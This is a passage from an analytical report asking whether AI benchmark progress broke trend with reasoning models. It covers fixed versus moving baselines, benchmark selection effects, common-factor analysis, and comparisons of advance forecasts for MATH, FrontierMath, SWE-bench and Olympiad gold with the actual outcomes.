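or a probability of 59%, compared with 85% for someone who started with even odds. This approach doesn't remove the arbitrary choice, but it makes the choice visible, and it shows that 17 records can't settle the matter for someone who began as a sceptic.

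### Fixed or moving windows

If progress keeps accelerating, a baseline that moves forward with the data gets steeper too, so an analyst might never find a break in the trend, however large the total increase. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue for a fixed window for this reason in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. In the invented example below, each year's gain is 30% larger than the last.

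| Year | Gain | Compared with the year before | Compared with year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | | |
| 2 | 13.0 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 16.9 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 22.0 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 5 | 28.6 | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |
| 6 | 37.1 | 1.3 times | 3.7 times |

A rule that flags a doubling of progress would trigger in year 4 with a fixed window and never with a moving one. Over the five years after year 1, the fixed window gives 6.8 extra years of progress and the moving window gives 1.5. AI Impacts' method shares the moving window's weakness.

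Anterola and colleagues want the fixed window for a warning threshold that several AI companies could share. A model would cross it if the company's progress since its previous leading model was at least five times the baseline rate, over at least three months. They tested the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the index:

Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos: 16 points in 134 days = 43.6 a year

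baseline, Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 16 points in 357 days = 16.4 a year

43.6 ÷ 16.4 = 2.7

Measured from Claude Opus 4.6 instead, which came out only two months before Mythos, the ratio is 3.3. Both are well below five.

A fixed window helps only if it ends before the change being measured. The baseline in this example ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, so it includes part of any speed-up that reasoning models caused. Anterola and colleagues allow either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone as the window, because companies' policies have referred to both. They point out that the longer window gives a more precise estimate, while 2024 alone gives a higher rate if progress had sped up by then. A higher baseline rate makes the threshold harder to cross.

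Whether o3's time horizon is ahead of the trend depends on the baseline. *METR time horizons now 10x year* compares METR's original doubling time of seven months with one of about three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3, the horizon doubled 2.29 times in just under ten months. That puts o3 about six months ahead of the original trend but nearly two months behind the newer one, because o3 and other reasoning models helped to set the newer rate.

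A moving window is still right for finding out whether progress was faster this year than last year, but it can't show whether reasoning models changed the pace, because each new reasoning model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

### A checklist for claims of a trend break

1. **Find the models behind the earlier rate.** If there are only two, or they cover less than a year, replace one and see how far the answer moves.
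2. **Move the early scores within their uncertainty ranges.** A result that goes from one year to ten depends mostly on measurement error.
3. **Look for a stall just before the gain.** If there was one, count from its beginning as well as its end.
4. **Check where the scores are on the scale.** Near zero or the ceiling, compare percentage points with log-odds and try more than one ceiling. For measures that grow by doubling, use doublings.
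5. **Check that the test conditions stayed the same.** A new agent program, a larger token limit or a corrected answer key can produce a jump by itself.
6. **Compare records with all major releases,** especially if companies began releasing models more often.
7. **Ask what else the analyst fitted.** A bend should beat a smooth curve as well as a straight line, with a penalty suited to the number of records.
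8. **Remove the newest model and fit the trend again.** If the break disappears, wait for the next few releases.
9. **Check the dates of the baseline window.** It should stay fixed and end before the supposed cause arrived.

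## How much does the answer depend on which benchmarks are counted?

Reasoning models scored higher than comparable chat models on most benchmarks, especially in mathematics, but gained almost nothing on a few, such as working out where a photo was taken. The measured speed-up therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks. That mix leans towards tasks that a computer can grade, for reasons that have little to do with AI progress.

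### How tests enter and leave the record

Developers have put much of their effort into mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to grade. They also choose which tests to report. Deveci and Ataman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google adopted many more tests of mathematics and programming after 2023 but no new ones of reading comprehension or common sense.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. EconoTimes (2026) notes that ARC-AGI-3's organiser also recorded 62.7% with its standard set-up, and that OpenAI gave no result for GDPval, its own test of professional work. Readers who rely on announcements see only the tests and set-ups that the developer picked. However, OpenAI did report other tests of office tasks, and the lack of a GDPval result doesn't mean that Astra did badly on it.

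Benchmark authors make a different selection when they discard problems that current models can solve. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that every model tested at the time had failed, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). This filtering can make one model look better than another when it is not. Suppose two equally good models each solve 500 of 1,000 candidate questions, with 400 in common. If the authors discard the 500 that the first model solved, the first scores 0% on the remaining questions and the second scores 20%. FrontierMath's writers aimed for problems beyond the models of 2024, so scores on their test also started near zero.

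Developers stop reporting scores on old tests once models do well on them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MATH-500 or MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though it cautions that developers may also skip a test because of cost or marketing. Of the 25 benchmarks on which Deveci and Ataman found no score of 80% or more, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025. Most tests that still separate models are therefore too new to have an earlier trend for comparison.

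Independent researchers also choose benchmarks partly by how widely they are used. Akhtar and colleagues' study of saturation included only benchmarks that appeared in at least five developers' reports. For the ECI, Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that are widely used and not yet saturated.

### Comparing models with and without reasoning

In 2025, Epoch AI compared reasoning models with the chat models they were probably built from, such as o1 with GPT-4o. Both models in a pair come from roughly the same period, so the comparison works even on benchmarks with no earlier trend. But it measures how much reasoning helped, not whether progress sped up.

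Epoch expressed the gain as the extra training computation a chat model would have needed to match it:

1. It fitted an S-curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against the computation used to train them.
2. It read off how much computation would have produced the reasoning model's score.
3. It divided that by the computation used to train the chat model.

Epoch estimated that o1's gain over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond was equivalent to using about nine times as much training computation. The estimates for a mock AIME and the hardest level of MATH were also around tenfold, but these figures are rough. For Anthropic's models the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, and Epoch had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Part of the gain comes from the extra computation that reasoning models use to answer.

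Epoch then looked at every benchmark in its collection that had scores for such pairs. About 10% showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Epoch warns that this probably overstates how widely reasoning helps, because benchmarks tend to consist of the closed, easily checked tasks on which reasoning models do best.

The exceptions included a creative writing test by Lech Mazur and GeoBench, which asks a model to give the coordinates of a photo. According to Epoch AI's *GeoBench*, a near-exact guess earns 5,000 points, and the points fall off exponentially with distance. A computer can't readily tell a good story from a dull one, which would explain why fiction gained little. It doesn't explain the GeoBench result, because a program can measure the error to the metre.

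Epoch suggests that GeoBench depends more on visual ability, and that developers had put less effort into improving it. But reasoning models did better on average on VPCT, which also uses images. On AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers, o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a chat model known for its writing. Epoch concluded that it is hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a given test.

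### Where later models gained little

Photo location has not improved steadily since then either. Goedecke, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, ran his own small test and found that newer OpenAI models did worse than o3:

| Model | Median error | Photos placed within 25 km |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 83 km | 58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 163 km | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 157 km | 39 |

The test cost about $15 to run, so small differences mean little, but the newer models' median error was nearly double. The journalism network GIJN describes a similar result from Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources. In one Bellingcat test, two versions of GPT-5 put a Dutch beach in France and were less accurate than earlier models. These results show that an ability can get worse while scores on the main benchmarks keep rising, though not that reasoning fails to help, because o3 is also a reasoning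 model.

Factual recall has also improved slowly, and longer reasoning can't recover a fact that a model never learned. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions, it found only a modest increase in accuracy. The hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to get right, changed more, falling from 92% to 51%. The main improvement was therefore that Astra more often declined to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

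Progress on office work is harder to judge. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested the two models at the top of the ECI and four others. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These tests can't show how fast models are improving at this kind of work, because a pass mark doesn't measure improvement below it and there are no results from older models.

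### One common factor, or several?

If models that do well on one test do well on all of them, a single number can summarise their scores. Krakauer measured how far this holds with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted average of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the share explained by this common factor is

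share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

Krakauer used four tests, MMLU, MATH, GSM8K and HumanEval, and divided the models by release date. If every pair of four tests has a correlation of 0.90, the first principal component explains 92.5% of the variance in standardized scores. If the tests are uncorrelated and there are many models, it explains 25%.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share explained by the common factor |
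|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% may mean that reasoning models' scores depend on two abilities instead of one general ability, but Krakauer warns that the last group has only four models, too few to confirm a second factor statistically. He suggests that this factor separates depth of search, which helps on MATH, from breadth of recall, which helps on MMLU.

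Four models have only three independent differences between them, so the variation can't spread over more than three factors. Even four unrelated tests would, by chance, give the largest factor a share of about 60% on average. The 64% is therefore almost useless as a measure of how strong the common factor was.

The groups of seven and eight models are better evidence. In those groups, the share had already fallen to 80% before reasoning models arrived, so something other than reasoning training must have contributed to the fall. Saturation may also have lowered the share, by leaving mostly noise in the differences between the leading models.

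When Krakauer pooled models from all periods, the common factor's share of the variation stayed above 90%. That figure is inflated because newer models beat older ones on almost everything. On a set of five tests, removing the time trend cut the share from 90% to 77%. On the broader set of tests behind the ECI, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first factor explained about half the variation. Other researchers have found anywhere from one factor to three, a range the *ADELE technical blog* attributes mainly to changes in the models tested and to sets of benchmarks that are too narrow.

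### What a weaker common factor does to an index

The choice of tests in an index hardly matters when all abilities improve together, but it partly determines the measured rate of progress when they improve at different rates. Suppose every ability improves by six points a year until reasoning models arrive, after which checkable skills improve by 16 points a year and everything else continues at six.

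| Weight of checkable tests in the index | Rate before | Rate after | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 15 | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 6 | 11 | 1.8 times |
| 10% | 6 | 7 | 1.2 times |

All three indices are calculated correctly, but they answer different questions.

The mix of benchmarks can also change over time. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this could explain the ECI's acceleration in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around the same time as reasoning models, and most tested mathematics, programming or multi-step reasoning. If such benchmarks make up more of the index, models good at them will rise above the old trend, even if their general ability isn't improving any faster. The essay also estimates that the newer benchmarks are about 1.5 times as sensitive to differences between models.

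Greater sensitivity shouldn't matter by itself, because the ECI estimates a separate slope for each test. But that correction works only if scores on every test follow the same S-shape, which nobody has established. Epoch's mathematics index partly answers the objection. It also sped up, which a shift from other subjects to mathematics can't explain, though a shift from older to newer mathematics tests could. The essay cites WeirdML as evidence for its case, because the one measure that showed no acceleration was also the only one based on a single test. It calls that case far from conclusive, which seems right. The objection is a good reason to distrust the exact size of the speed-up, but a weaker reason to doubt that it happened.

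### Mathematics and software on separate scales

Epoch AI scales its mathematics and software indices to match the general one, so a mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 170. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores:

| Model | General | Mathematics | Software |
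|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | not given | not given |

Astra set the mathematics record but scored three points below Fable 5.1 on software. Astra's mathematics and software scores differ by six points, or about five months of progress at the reasoning models' rate of 14 points a year. Small differences call for some caution, because Epoch AI put Fable 5.1's general score at 166 in October, two points above Lee's figure.

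Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the opposite profile in most generations of Anthropic's models. By Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, however, the mathematics score was within a point of the general one, so Claude's mathematics had been improving faster than its overall score. Mathematics and software can therefore improve at different rates within one company. But because Epoch scales both to the general index, these scores can't show whether mathematics as a whole sped up more than software.

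### A general speed-up or a narrow one?

AI progress may have sped up across the board, with mathematics and programming simply the best measured areas, or it may have sped up only on tasks whose answers can be checked. Evidence that scores rise together fits either explanation. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives every score, and a "contingent" one, in which developers work on each ability separately but on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both.

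Correlations between benchmarks don't answer this question either. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The difference is fairly small, but rank correlations compare only the order of the models. If every new model were better than the last at both mathematics and writing, the correlation would be perfect even if mathematics scores rose ten times as fast.

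The narrow reading is wrong if it means that models improved only on checkable tasks, since they also improved on AidanBench, and checkability didn't help them on GeoBench. The choice of tasks developers train models on probably matters more, and checkable tasks are the easiest to train on. Games fit this pattern. Epoch AI reports that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game isn't a mathematics or programming test, but a computer can check whether the player won.

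The paired comparisons support gains on most benchmarks, with the largest in mathematics and programming, but they don't show that progress sped up in other areas. Showing that would require a record of performance on hard-to-grade work that goes back before 2024. Ratings based on which of two answers people prefer could provide one, but Epoch AI leaves them out of the ECI because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

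## How did the scores compare with forecasts recorded in advance?

In 2022, two years before the first reasoning model, forecasters missed the MATH score by a wide margin. When o1 came out, it beat a 2022 forecast by a similar margin, measured in years. Forecasts made after o3's announcement were often close and sometimes too high. People's surprise at reasoning models is therefore weak evidence that these models broke the trend.

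A forecast recorded in advance is a useful second baseline because nobody can adjust it to fit the result. An analyst who fits a trend today already knows the scores and can choose the records, scale and curve that make a gain look large or small. A forecaster can also account for reasons to expect faster or slower progress than the trend suggests.

Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, shows how this works. In July 2022 the record on MATH had just gone from 6.9% to 50.3%, or about 2.9 points a month. A straight line would have reached 85% by June 2023. But Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist, had noticed that progress on a new test often slows after the first big gain, so he guessed that it would be 60% as fast:

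50.3 + 0.6 × 12 × 2.9 = 71%

He also made an estimate from a list of likely improvements, such as better ways of choosing among a model's answers, and again got about 71%. He then raised his forecast to 73%, closer to the public forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions. The actual score was 69.6%, so his forecast was off by about three points, while the straight line was off by more than 15.

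A forecast can miss because progress was unusual or because the forecaster misjudged normal progress. Forecast errors from years without reasoning models help distinguish between these causes.

### MATH forecasts before o1

In August 2021 Steinhardt's group paid for forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that rewards accurate forecasters. The forecasters expected the best MATH score to be 12.7% in June 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022. Steinhardt (2023) wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* that this result was in the far right tail of what the forecasters had thought possible.

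Luck played a part, because Google published Minerva's score on the day the question closed. Had it published a day later, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. The 50.3% also came from a majority vote, which the rules allowed, but Minerva's single-attempt score of 33.6% was still more than twice the forecast.

The next year's forecasts were much better. Steinhardt had given a 41% chance of a score below the 69.6% reached in June 2023, and Hypermind's median forecast was 64.1%. But Hypermind's forecasters did badly again on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, where the result was far above the range they expected.

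In July 2022, Metaculus forecasters also made longer-range predictions for MATH, with medians of 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025. o1 scored 94.8% in September 2024, which was still the record at the end of the year, according to the Metaculus question *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (Barnett, 2021). If scores had kept rising at the forecast rate of five points a year, they would have reached 94.8% about 1.4 years after June 2025, or 2.2 years after o1 did. Extrapolating the forecasts in log-odds instead makes that gap 3.0 years.

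| Result | Forecast made | Points above forecast | Log-odds above forecast | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva, June 2022 | August 2021 | 37.6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| o1, September 2024 | July 2022 | 10.8 | 1.2 | 2.2–3.0 |

The o1 figures in the last column are less reliable because they extend the forecast beyond its final date. The o1 result wasn't clearly a bigger surprise than Minerva's, even though o1 beat a forecast more than two years old and Minerva beat one only ten months old.

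### Low odds for Olympiad gold

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events of all kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities for four AI results:

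| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad gold in 2025 was the biggest surprise. Experts had expected it in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

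But the superforecasters' predictions were already on course to be too low before reasoning models existed. In August 2023, when the chat model GPT-4 held the MMLU record, Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the 2024 score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, a level they had given only a 5% chance of being exceeded. In the tournament's first round, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above Minerva's score that summer, though they later raised it.

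Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who had long disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, made a bet on the same event. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at an Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, within the contestants' time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AlphaProof's silver-medal result in 2024 wouldn't have counted even with one more point, because it took days. In 2025, OpenAI ran its model in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, according to *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Christiano later accepted that he had lost.

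Yudkowsky had given gold a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky's judgement by only two to one. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which the gold-medal systems of 2025 failed to do.

Christiano had warned that the bet would provide little evidence about whether trends continue, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate and few people had worked on the problem. But he said a gold medal would raise his probability of a very sudden AI takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on smooth scaling. That is a reasonable update about how AI develops, but the Olympiad still has no earlier trend to measure the result against, and the low odds on gold are not a substitute for one.

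### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Everyone who answered could have known about o1-preview, but some answered before OpenAI announced o3. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

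| Test | Record before o3 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |

The last column covers people who also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average, 81% of the ranges did, so these forecasters judged their uncertainty well, although five related tests over a single year are a small sample.

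The overall FrontierMath median was close to the actual result because two opposite errors cancelled out. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before o3's announcement and about ten points too high among those who answered afterwards. Knowing about o1-preview evidently hadn't prepared the early group for o3. The later group had seen OpenAI's score of about 25% for o3, while the highest score in Epoch's own tests was about 19%. Epoch's tests determined the final result, so this gap may explain part of the later group's overestimate.

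Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Some had argued that programming suited reasoning models especially well and that developers would tune their models for the test. Binksmith and colleagues didn't count o3's announced score of about 72% as the record, because they understood it to allow five attempts per task.

Scores on Cybench, a hacking test, rose faster than survey respondents expected. Epoch AI read their explanations and found that many had relied on a sense that the test was hard rather than extrapolating from earlier scores. Others had assumed that companies would avoid publicising high scores on such a test. The survey's organisers also listed the record as 35%, unaware that o1 had already scored 45% in a US government evaluation.

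### A statistical forecast for SWE-bench

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a formula instead of people's judgement. In February 2025 they compared six ways of predicting a test score, starting from either a model's release date or the computation used to train it. Two methods went straight to the score. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, which was either the common factor in a model's scores on other tests or its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. With ratings, the method has two steps:

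rating = c × date + d

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a × rating + b)))

To check the methods, they divided 38 models into four groups by release date and predicted each later group's scores from the groups before it. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for record-setting models.

| Intermediate step | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
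| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that in January 2026 models would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified with the best agent programs and 54% with a simple one. It based the forecast on models' release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings, because both are public for almost every leading model.

The best score by then was 80.9%, six points below the forecast but within the method's usual error. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the forecast might be too low, because their method did not account for reasoning models using more computation to answer.

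The forecast for simple programs was too low. By July 2025 the SWE-bench team had reached 65% with a program of about 100 lines, 11 points above the forecast for six months later. The team's program wasn't identical to the one in the forecast, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that models improved faster than the method predicted, and that elaborate agent programs added less than they had before.

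Some expectations for 2025 were much too high. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes an argument for very fast progress that had seemed fairly convincing, in which models might have reached a time horizon of eight hours on METR's measure by August 2025. GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes, almost two doublings short. The post concludes that progress on programming tasks was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

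### Were the errors larger before September 2024?

The largest error in the table below is from 2022, but the errors didn't shrink steadily after reasoning models arrived. A positive error means forecasters underestimated the score.

| Forecast | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|
| MATH in June 2022, made in 2021 | +1.9 |
| MATH in June 2023, made by Steinhardt in 2022 | −0.2 |
| MATH in September 2024, made on Metaculus in 2022 | +1.2 |
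| FrontierMath at the end of 2025, made before o3's announcement | about +1.7 |
| FrontierMath at the end of 2025, made after it | about −0.4 |
| Cybench at the end of 2025 | +1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, AI Digest survey | −0.5 |

The two biggest forecasting errors were on MATH in 2021 and FrontierMath in late 2024, when each was a new, very hard test with a best score below 7% and hardly any earlier results. Forecasters expected slow early progress, but on each test a single model then made a large gain. Forecasts made soon afterwards were much closer. Minerva, which made the gain on MATH, was not a reasoning model, so forecasters can miss a large gain even when no reasoning model is involved.

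The periods are also hard to compare because the forecasters changed. Half of the AI Digest respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, while the superforecasters of 2022 were far more cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in Steinhardt's experiment, generalist forecasters kept underestimating progress after machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. The smaller errors in 2025 may therefore reflect only a more optimistic group of forecasters.

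Forecasters tend to underestimate benchmark scores, so another underestimate is weaker evidence that a trend has broken. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found the same tendency in an earlier Metaculus tournament. If, for example, forecasters underestimate scores 90% of the time when a trend breaks and 60% of the time when it doesn't, an underestimate multiplies the odds of a break by only 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Someone who put the chance of a break in 2024 at 50% would then raise it to 60%.

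The MATH forecasts support the same conclusion as the trend line. o1's gain was large, but forecasters had been just as wrong about Minerva. The early FrontierMath forecasts are better evidence that o3 was unusual, because the forecasters already knew about reasoning models and many expected rapid progress. But they had no earlier trend to work from either, so we can't tell from their surprise whether o3 broke a trend.
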